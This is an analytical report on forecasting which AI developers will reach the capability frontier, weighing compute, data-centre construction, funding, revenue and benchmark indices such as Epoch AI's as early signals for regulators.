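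Distillation requires little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would come to about 100 billion tokens at around 10,000 per exchange.

The essay's main reservations about distillation are that small models lose ability, that they may do well on familiar benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and that some skills need trial-and-error training that copying can't replace. Developers can also restrict access to their best models, as Google did in autumn 2026 when it released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first, though distillation may not have been the reason. The essay's overall guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by several times without closing it, but it does not rule out a breakthrough that could do more.

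A rough calculation supports that guess. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's capacity has what OpenAI had 20 months earlier. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. If the tenfold gap applies to the best Chinese developers, they have made up about 13 months, which at a fourfold annual growth rate is equivalent to having about 4.5 times as much compute. The calculation doesn't separate the gain from distillation from the gain from copying or invention.

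The strongest evidence against the essay came three months later, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that the model scored 57, third overall. It was ahead of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 on 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on 51. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Meta's laboratory used by itself. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Moonshot very probably had much less computing power than Meta, and its model still scored higher.

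Moonshot then fell further behind. On the version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, and by mid-November it trailed Claude Fable 5.2, then the leader, by 19. The new tests may explain part of the change, because 60% of the index now uses private questions or answers that developers can't prepare for, which would fit the warning about familiar benchmarks. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, a set of long tasks in a computer terminal, so its ability was not limited to old questions.

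The essay's claim has held up for first place, since no laboratory with a compute shortfall anywhere near tenfold has taken the lead. It has held up less well if the frontier includes every laboratory within a few months of the leader. For example, a regulator who watched only the five largest users of compute would have missed Moonshot in July.

### xAI's data centres and Meta's lag

xAI began by renting. It trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s belonging to Oracle, then built Colossus 1 in Memphis. The first 100,000 chips there were running by September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that a second 100,000 were running by February 2025. At the end of 2024, about 18 months after its founding, xAI had nearly as much capacity as Anthropic and about half as much as OpenAI. Grok 4 came within the margin of error of the best model the following July.

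No other newcomer has built as much computing power as quickly as xAI, and its rise suggests that enough chips can bring a new company close to the frontier in about two years. The chips did not put xAI in first place, and Epoch AI describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. xAI's models improved sharply in 2026 after a weaker period. Grok 4.6 scored 23 points more than Grok 4.3, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described a company "long stuck in AI's second tier" closing on the leaders. By then xAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) attributes the next model to a larger base model and longer training on harder tasks, both of which take more compute.

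SpaceX also had spare capacity, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Presumably SpaceX valued the rent more than what its own laboratory could have done with the chips, which suggests it did not think computing power alone determines who reaches the frontier.

Meta is the clearest evidence that computing power alone isn't enough to reach the frontier. At the end of 2024, its AI laboratory probably had slightly more capacity than Anthropic, and the parent company owned about 829,000 H100-equivalents. A year later, Anthropic was one point from first place, while Meta had no model close to the frontier. Meta's recovery in 2026 followed both a recruitment drive and a roughly fourfold increase in the laboratory's computing power during 2025, so their effects are hard to separate. But the recruits could start large experiments immediately only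 because Meta had the chips.

A company seems to need a large amount of compute to take first place, but not the most. Anthropic competed for first place with about half the capacity of OpenAI or Google at the end of 2024. Every company that has led Epoch's index since GPT-4 is among the five largest users of compute, and none is known to have had less than about a third of what its biggest rival had, though this evidence comes from only three companies. Moonshot's results suggest that a company can get within a few months of the leader with considerably less compute.

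### Construction as an early signal

The Memphis chamber of commerce announced xAI's Colossus 1 project in June 2024, 13 months before xAI released Grok 4. Anyone who noted the project's size could have identified xAI as a serious competitor while its best model was still well behind.

The size of data centre that deserves notice changes quickly, however. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. At that pace, a record-breaking site has an eighth of the record capacity 21 months later. A regulator would need to raise any cut-off regularly or set it as a fraction of the largest site's capacity.

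Images of a building also don't identify its tenant. Someone tracking Memphis from above would have credited Colossus 1's computing power to xAI, but Anthropic has used most of it since the 2026 deal. Amazon has a large data centre in Mississippi that at least one industry analyst believes serves Anthropic. Epoch AI considers this likely but is unsure whether Anthropic is the only user. For laboratories that rent computing power, contracts are more informative than construction, but companies often announce contracts late or leave out the amount of capacity.

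Data centres' opening dates are uncertain too. Many companies received Nvidia's GB200 servers in early 2025 but could not run them for months because they overheated. Satellite images can help show when computing capacity was added. SpaceX disclosed that it had 1 GW of computing capacity at the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for the previous December. Epoch AI estimated from its satellite-based model that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January.

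Most known plans concern companies that regulators already watch. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low tens of gigawatts in 2027, and outside forecasts give OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. A deal by a smaller company, the start-up Reflection AI, may be more informative. Reflection has agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so at the same price Reflection would get about 46,000. That is less than 3% of what OpenAI used in December 2025, but more than twice the number of chips xAI used to train Grok 2.

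## Funding, revenue and spending

Money and computing power are largely the same signal, because developers spend most of their money on chips. Reflection's contract with SpaceX costs $1.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the $2 billion the start-up raised in October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, 70% of it on computing power for research ($4.1 billion) and on running models for customers ($2.7 billion). But a company has to find the money before it can use the chips, so funding may be the earlier signal.

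### What the four figures measure

Money raised is the most commonly reported figure, and it often includes money that a company hasn't received. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but its non-profit received about $130 million in donations. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, received $10 billion at first and was due the rest by the end of the year. Epoch AI also records large share sales by employees and other existing holders, which bring the company no money.

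A valuation is the value of the whole company at the price investors paid for their part of it. If a company raises $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion including the new money, investors think it was worth about $9 billion before. The company receives only $1 billion from the deal, so its valuation measures expectations and is a poor guide to what it can afford.

Revenue reports usually give an annualised figure, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 or the latest quarter's multiplied by four. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion annualised. Its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when customers buy a model through a cloud company, Anthropic books the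 full price and OpenAI books only its own share. If a customer pays $100 and the developer's share is $20, Anthropic would book $100 in revenue and OpenAI would book $20.

Spending on compute is the closest of the four to actual capacity, at least for companies that rent. But prices vary. Anthropic told investors that it pays much more for capacity on short contracts than on multi-year ones, and blamed the short contracts for most of its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Its spending may therefore have grown faster than the number of chips it uses. The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less informative, because most of it came from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

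### How early the money shows

A $1 billion cut-off allows a simple comparison of funding and revenue. The table covers the three investor-backed American companies that have reached the frontier, including xAI, which qualifies under the looser definition.

| Company | Had raised $1 billion | Reached the frontier | Annualised revenue of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2019 | March 2022 | 2023 |
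| Anthropic | Early 2023 | February 2024 | Around the start of 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | July 2025 | Not by late 2025 |

Funding signalled that OpenAI would reach the frontier 32 months before it did, with about a year's warning for Anthropic and 14 months' for xAI. Revenue came too late in all three cases. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye, although GPT-3.5 led Epoch's index for most of that year. Customers pay for a model only after it exists, so revenue is more useful for confirming that an organisation has reached the frontier than for predicting it.

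Loans can be an early sign of particular data centres. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to spend $50 billion on infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to the project. About $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google-designed chips, and another $15.2 billion is for five data centres. Investors lent the money for the buildings before construction began, and so before any satellite image could have shown them. The lenders are releasing the money for the chips in about 16 stages, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

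The sums also give a rough idea of future capacity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, so $50 billion should buy about 1.3 gigawatts, close to the 1.43 gigawatts the five sites are designed for.

A search for Anthropic's funding rounds would miss all of this debt because Anthropic isn't the borrower. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It repays the lenders from Anthropic's lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip maker Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Separate project companies borrow to build the data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack rents these for Anthropic's use, and Google backs part of the rent.

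The interest rates are a rough forecast of Anthropic's prospects. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without its backing pays 8.5%. The difference overstates the value of the backing, because the lower-rate debt is also repaid first. Still, some investors risked billions on Anthropic without that backing before most of its 2026 growth.

### Well-funded companies that fell back

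Many companies raised large sums but didn't reach the frontier. The four in the table were among the best-known AI start-ups of 2022 and 2023. The amounts that Microsoft and Google paid come from press reports.

| Company | Largest early round | Valuation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | $1.3 billion, June 2023 | $4 billion | Microsoft hired most of the staff in March 2024 and paid about $650 million, mainly to license the technology |
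| Adept | $350 million, March 2023 | At least $1 billion | Amazon hired the chief executive and much of the team in June 2024 |
| Character.AI | $150 million, March 2023 | $1 billion | Google rehired the founders in August 2024 and paid about $2.7 billion, mainly for a licence |
| Stability AI | $101 million, October 2022 | About $1 billion | The chief executive resigned in March 2024, and new investors rescued the company that June |

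Stability AI was known for generating images, and its language models were never close to the best. Adept wanted to build software that could operate other software, and Character.AI's main product let people chat with invented characters. Character.AI was a sound investment because its investors made money from the Google deal, but they were judging whether the company would become more valuable, not whether it would train a leading model.

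Inflection is a more serious false alarm because it was trying to build the same kind of model as the leading companies. It closely resembled Anthropic in mid-2023. Researchers from leading laboratories had helped to found both companies, and each had raised about $1.5 billion by the end of June, so their funding totals alone could not have distinguished them. Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders less than three weeks after Anthropic first topped Epoch's index.

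Anthropic's and Inflection's funding totals diverged that autumn. Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic in September and Google up to $2 billion in October, while Inflection announced no further round. A forecaster who kept updating would have had about five months' notice. Amazon and Google may have known more than the public did about Anthropic's next model. If so, forecasters could have inferred some of that knowledge from the size of the investments.

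As far as public reports show, three start-ups had raised at least $1 billion mainly to develop general-purpose models by the end of 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. A forecaster who predicted that all three would hold first place would have been right about two, a precision of 67%. But OpenAI had already led by then, so only Anthropic and Inflection were new predictions, and of those only Anthropic has held first place.

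Lowering the cut-off to $100 million would have added at least 13 names, including Adept, Character.AI, Stability AI, Canada's Cohere, Israel's AI21 Labs and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Precision would have fallen to 13% (2 of 16), about three times that of GCRI's 2020 list. The figure would be 25% if xAI and Moonshot counted as hits for coming within a few months of the leader.

Moonshot shows the risk of writing companies off too soon. It was one of China's "six little dragons", a group of start-ups that also included MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai), StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Osawa's *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles* described all six as struggling after DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. By that December, several of the six had stopped developing foundation models, according to Caixin Global (2025), and Zhipu had lost 2.36 billion yuan in six months on revenue of 191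 million. Someone scoring the six then could reasonably have called them all false alarms. Seven months later, Moonshot had the third-best model on Artificial Analysis' index.

### Developers that had no investors to report

Google DeepMind is funded by Google and has no funding rounds, so any list based on money raised will miss it. Such a list can include at most two of the top three developers of November 2026, a recall of 67%. Meta also funds its own laboratory, so the list can include at most three of the five laboratories in Epoch AI's computing estimates, a recall of 60%.

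Outsiders can see what the parent companies spend, but not how much of it goes to frontier models. The net borrowing of five large American technology companies rose from $90 billion in 2025 to $163 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a news report on research by the consultancy Rhodium Group. We can infer from this that the parents are expanding quickly as a group, but little about any one laboratory. A laboratory's revenue is also hard to separate from its parent's, so Epoch AI had to estimate Google DeepMind's by comparing Gemini's web and app traffic with that of ChatGPT and Claude.

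In China, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi also pay for their models out of established businesses, and DeepSeek began with money from its parent hedge fund. In mid-July 2026, Tencent and Xiaomi both had models among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between developers' models (Fortune (2026)). Popularity there depends on price as well as quality, so this doesn't prove that either company is near the frontier. Fortune also quotes an analyst on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that Meituan, the food-delivery company, trained on Chinese-made chips. A forecaster who tracked only investment in AI start-ups would have had no reason to look at Meituan.

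Developers without outside investors become more visible in funding data when they seek outside money, though this can come late. DeepSeek had been famous for well over a year when China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reported that it was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of $74 billion.

### The new laboratories of 2024 to 2026

Investors now put billions into laboratories that have released nothing. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, and it raised $1 billion within three months. Press reports described another round of $2 billion in March 2025. By July 2026 the company had raised $7 billion, according to PitchBook figures in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The two publicised rounds account for less than half of that total, so anyone relying on news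 reports of them would have underestimated SSI's resources.

Headcount would have been a worse guide, because a cut-off of 50 staff would have excluded SSI, which only 33 people on LinkedIn listed as their employer.

That July Nvidia agreed to invest more in SSI, and press reports put the amount at $5 billion. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, explaining, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). At the time SSI was valued at $32 billion and had no product or revenue. In late August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that a first product might be close.

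Nvidia had seen SSI's secret research before it agreed to invest, so it was better informed than most investors. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, so it could gain from funding SSI even if SSI never leads.

Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, has released more. It raised $2 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $12 billion, and in July 2026 published an open-weight model called Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the size of the run. The model uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, and trained on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

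6 × 4.1 × 10¹⁰ × 4.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about half the estimate for GPT-4, which was more than three years old by then. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged Inkling wasn't the best model available. The company's own tests placed it below the leading American models and some Chinese ones, according to *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* (董). Inkling's design drew on DeepSeek-V3, and the later stages of its training used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

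Investors were still interested in Thinking Machines Lab. By September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the valuation at $40 billion or more before the new investment, over three times the earlier figure. In November the company was still preparing the round, and a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta (Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). If the deal closes, the company will have several times as much money as it had for Inkling but fewer of the people who built Inkling.

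It is too early to call these laboratories false alarms. xAI took about two years from its founding to come close to the best model, and Anthropic took about three years to lead. SSI is more than two years old and has no public model to score, but it won't turn three until mid-2027, around the time its tenfold expansion is due. Thinking Machines Lab will turn three in early 2028. Reflection AI, which started in 2024, is in much the same position as SSI, and its rented chips could change its prospects quickly.

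The larger problem for a regulator is that having raised $1 billion no longer sets a company apart. In 2019 a regulator could have identified OpenAI almost from that fact alone, but by 2024 a company could raise that much in its first three months.

### Money and position among the leaders

Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate close to $40 billion. Epoch AI calculates that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026 (Epoch AI). Anthropic's latest annual rate is about 80% of that, whereas in 2025 it spent 42% as much as OpenAI. The 80% figure overstates Anthropic's position because it compares a recent quarter with OpenAI's whole year, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

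Anthropic had the top model in November 2026, so faster growth in spending went with a higher rank. But Anthropic first took the lead two months into 2024, and in 2023 it had spent at about a ninetieth of its present rate. So a fixed cut-off on the level of spending would go out of date as quickly as one on data-centre size.

One developer's spending can also support another's models. xAI had raised about $22 billion by September 2025 and spent heavily on its Memphis data centres. Anthropic now pays $15 billion a year for computing power there, under a contract through 2029 (Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year*). That is more than a third of Anthropic's current spending on compute.

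Revenue trends did predict later revenue. In early 2026 Epoch AI projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in annualised revenue by mid-year if both kept growing as they had, though it called the extrapolation aggressive. Anthropic passed $47 billion by May and reached $65 billion by the end of July, when OpenAI was at about $40 billion. The forecast was right on the reported figures, although Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales contributed to its lead.

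Higher revenue helps a company build later models because it pays for chips and reassures lenders. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Private companies don't have to disclose such commitments, and outsiders know about these only because Anthropic has applied to sell shares to the public.

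The link between revenue and capability is much weaker in China. Epoch AI found that six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. A news report on the study, by 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives annualised revenue for each:

| Company | Annualised revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
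| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures are rough. The $500 million figure for DeepSeek comes from China Money Network, and the entries for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models. Even so, in the summer when Moonshot's model ranked third in the world, the company earned a quarter as much as ByteDance and about a fortieth as much as OpenAI.

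Open weights explain part of the gap, since other companies can sell the same model and take revenue from its developer. By one estimate, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August, other companies began hosting it within hours. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, even though total use of the model rose by 17%.

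Investors seem to be basing valuations on more than current revenue. They value Moonshot at about 50 times its annualised revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic, according to 鞭牛士Bianews. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2025, less than Inflection alone had raised. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion).

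Some of that money arrived before Moonshot's success in July and some after, so it's hard to say how much of it was a prediction. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August, the month after Kimi K3 came out. State funds and related institutions also provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, and their decisions may reflect industrial policy as much as confidence in a particular company.

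## Benchmark results

Investors raised their valuation of Moonshot after its new model did well on tests, and most observers also judge developers by test scores. These scores measure the models themselves rather than the money and chips used to make them. Their value for forecasting depends on whether developers' current scores predict who will have the best model later.

### How an index combines many tests

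Developers rarely run all their models on the same tests, so a simple average of scores would be misleading. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability (C), and each benchmark a difficulty (D) and a slope (α). A model's expected score on a benchmark is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

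expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer adjusts them together until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula with more than 50 benchmarks, and its fitting method also produces an uncertainty range for each model.

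Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both, so its expected scores are:

- WeirdML: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59%
- ARC-AGI: 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72%

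The calculation can also be reversed to estimate capability from a score. If the model got 64% on WeirdML instead of 59%, its estimated capability from that test alone would be about 2.6 points higher. Five extra percentage points on ARC-AGI would add only about 1.3. The best models are often less than one capability point apart, so a few lucky answers on one test could change their order. Using many tests makes this less likely.

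The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The size of a point is also partly arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point step may not mean the same at one end of the scale as at the other. This is a good reason to distrust gaps measured in points. Lags measured in months are more reliable because they depend only on when the leader first reached a given level, which stretching the scale would not change.

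### Changes of leader in 2025 and 2026

Individual models stay at the top for a median of about seven weeks, but companies stay longer because they often replace their own leading model. In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, eleven models set a new record between the start of 2025 and mid-August 2026, but the leading company changed only five times. Google led from 31 March to 16 April 2025 and again from 18 November to 11 December 2025, and Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI on 9 June 2026. OpenAI led for the rest of the period, or 82% of the days.

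A simple forecast is that the company that leads today will also lead in six months. On these scores, that forecast would have been right for 69% of the days on which someone could have made it. Always naming OpenAI would have been right for 78%, though only hindsight would justify that. Any more elaborate indicator of who will be first should beat the simple forecast.

Some of the changes of leader are doubtful, both because the margins are small and because Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which can change who led in the past. In its June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, the refitted scores were 161.7 and 162.5, which put Anthropic in the lead from June onwards.

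A bigger revision affects Google. In an Epoch AI dataset that predates the 2026 models, Google had the lead in May 2024, with a single score of 132.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the newer data, the May and September versions of that model have separate scores of 127.2 and 132.7, and neither was the best model when it came out. On the newer scores, Google did not lead until March 2025.

Anthropic has ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index since June 2026, except for a short period after Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, three points more than any other model, and the next two models were also Anthropic's (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, a revision of the index later that month lowered almost every score by around six points.

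### The companies behind the leader

The group near the top has been more stable than first place. The table ranks developers by their best model on each date, using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026.

| Place | End of 2024 | End of June 2025 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| 2 | Google | Google | Google | OpenAI |
| 3 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Moonshot |
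| 4 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | xAI | Google |
| 5 | Microsoft | xAI | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
| 6 | xAI | Alibaba | Moonshot | xAI |
| 7 | Alibaba | Mistral | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
| 8 | Meta | Meta | Z.ai | Meta |

Seven of the top eight companies at the end of 2024 were also in the top eight in August 2026, with Moonshot replacing Microsoft. The first column would have made a good watch list, since it included all three leading developers of November 2026 nearly two years ahead. That is a recall of 100%, with a precision of 38% (3 ÷ 8). The early notice is less impressive because OpenAI and Anthropic had already led by the end of 2024.

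The places below third are less meaningful. At the end of 2024, less than half a point separated Alibaba, Meta and ninth-placed Mistral. Meta dropped to tenth a year later, then recovered in 2026.

The frontier group seemed to expand in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis reported that six laboratories had a model scoring above 50 in mid-July, up from two in early June. Part of that growth was inevitable, because more companies pass any fixed score as models improve. The number of companies within six points of the leader on Epoch AI's index rose less, from one in mid-June to three in mid-August.

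### How much warning earlier scores gave

If scores are an early signal, a company should score close to the leader some time before it takes the lead. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, six companies that had not yet led have released a model within three points of the best one available.

| Company | First model within three points | Points behind | Led later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 1.6 | Yes, from March 2025 |
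| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 1.0 | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2, July 2024 | 2.5 | No |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 3.0 | No |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | 0.6 | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 2.7 | No |

Only Google went on to lead, so precision was 17%. Anthropic is missing because it was never closer than 5.1 points to the leader before it took first place. Recall was therefore 50%, since Google was one of two companies that led for the first time in this period. A cut-off of six points would have identified Anthropic almost seven months before it led and Google more than ten months before. It would also have added Moonshot and Microsoft, giving a precision of 22% (two of nine).

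These figures overstate how well the indicator would have worked in 2023, because Epoch AI calculated the scores later and forecasters then had only separate test results. If the frontier includes companies a few months behind, all six in the table count as successes, but the indicator gave almost no lead time.

Trends in the gap would not have helped much. Google was 1.6 points behind in May 2024 but 6.5 behind in January 2025, two months before it led. Moonshot was 11.5 points behind in mid-June 2026 and 5.2 behind a month later. Meta fell from one point behind in July 2024 to nearly 12 behind with Llama 4 in April 2025. It then had no new model on the index for a year, until Muse Spark came within about six points.

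A company's score changes only when it releases a model. Meta's scores made it look like a weak developer until April 2026, although its recruitment drive had been public since June 2025.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by a fairly steady interval. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025. When it repeated the analysis for January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap in scores of about 8 points, according to its newsletter of 1 June.

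To get that figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous test, and requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raises the average lag to six months.

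The longer figure fits better with the rest of Epoch AI's data. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a rise of 8 points takes about seven months.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index combines about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well models can exploit security flaws. Epoch AI found that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months.

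Open-weight models are not always further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber ability.

If open-weight models stay four months behind the leader, they will not overtake it while it keeps improving. To erase a four-month lag in two years, open-weight developers would have to make 28 months' worth of progress in 24, about 17% faster than the leaders. The measured lag instead grew from three months to four, though a change that small could easily be noise.

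But the lag describes open-weight models, not particular companies. Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max only as a paid service, and OpenAI has released open-weight models that are weaker than its closed ones. Chinese developers' closed models could catch up while the open-weight lag stayed the same. One company can also jump ahead of the average, as Moonshot did in July.

For a regulator, the lag is probably more useful for predicting when a capability will spread than who will lead. AISI describes it as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a lag of six to seven months, open-weight models would match them in October or November.

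That forecast assumes that the future lag will equal the past one. *How far behind are open models?* distinguishes how long ago closed models had today's open-weight ability from how long open-weight models will take to reach today's closed ability. Planning requires the second figure, which nobody can measure until open-weight models have caught up. An unusually large jump by a closed model could make the wait much longer than average.

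### Tuned, copied and hidden ability

Developers can raise a benchmark score by training the skills it tests, without making the model better in general. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public tests. The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider on Artificial Analysis' newer index, which fits that explanation. A forecaster who relied on public scores might therefore put too many open-weight developers near the frontier.

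Private tests are the obvious remedy for inflated public scores, but independent testing doesn't always find inflation. Epoch AI's scores put GLM-5.2 about seven months behind the leader at its release, and CAISI's own evaluations put it six months behind, so in this case the public index did not overstate an open-weight model's performance.

Distillation also makes scores harder to interpret, because it can bring a company close to the leader without enabling it to go further by itself. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab trained partly on data from Kimi K2.5, has almost the same score as that model on Epoch AI's index, 148.7 against 148.2. The match may be a coincidence, but it is what you would expect if copying brings a model to about the level of the one it copies. A high score that comes mostly from copying is weaker evidence that a company will take first place, but it still matters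 for oversight because a copied ability can be just as dangerous as an original one.

Companies don't release everything they have, and this is the hardest fault in benchmark results to correct. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found to be about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber tests. Epoch AI's general index has no score for it, so OpenAI was the public leader that spring. Anthropic may have had the stronger model for at least part of that time.

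Even a delay between announcement and release can change when an organisation is recorded as leading. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Counting o3 from its announcement would move Google's first lead from March to November 2025, because o3 scores higher than the Gemini model that took first place in March. The version OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released, so the right date is debatable.

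Open-weight developers sometimes hold models back too, but usually for less time. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, after finding that the model was very good at exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

Developers know more about their unreleased models than any public index can show. Anthropic has built its own version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not comparable with those of the public index. A regulator that could see such results before release would gain some lead time, though only for companies it already had access to.

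Companies without a model, such as SSI, have no score. Thinking Machines Lab had none until July 2026, when its smaller model, Inkling-Small, entered the index at 150.2, about the level OpenAI had reached with GPT-5 eleven months earlier. Before then, forecasters could have identified the company as a candidate only from indicators such as funding and the founders' previous employers.

### Prediction markets

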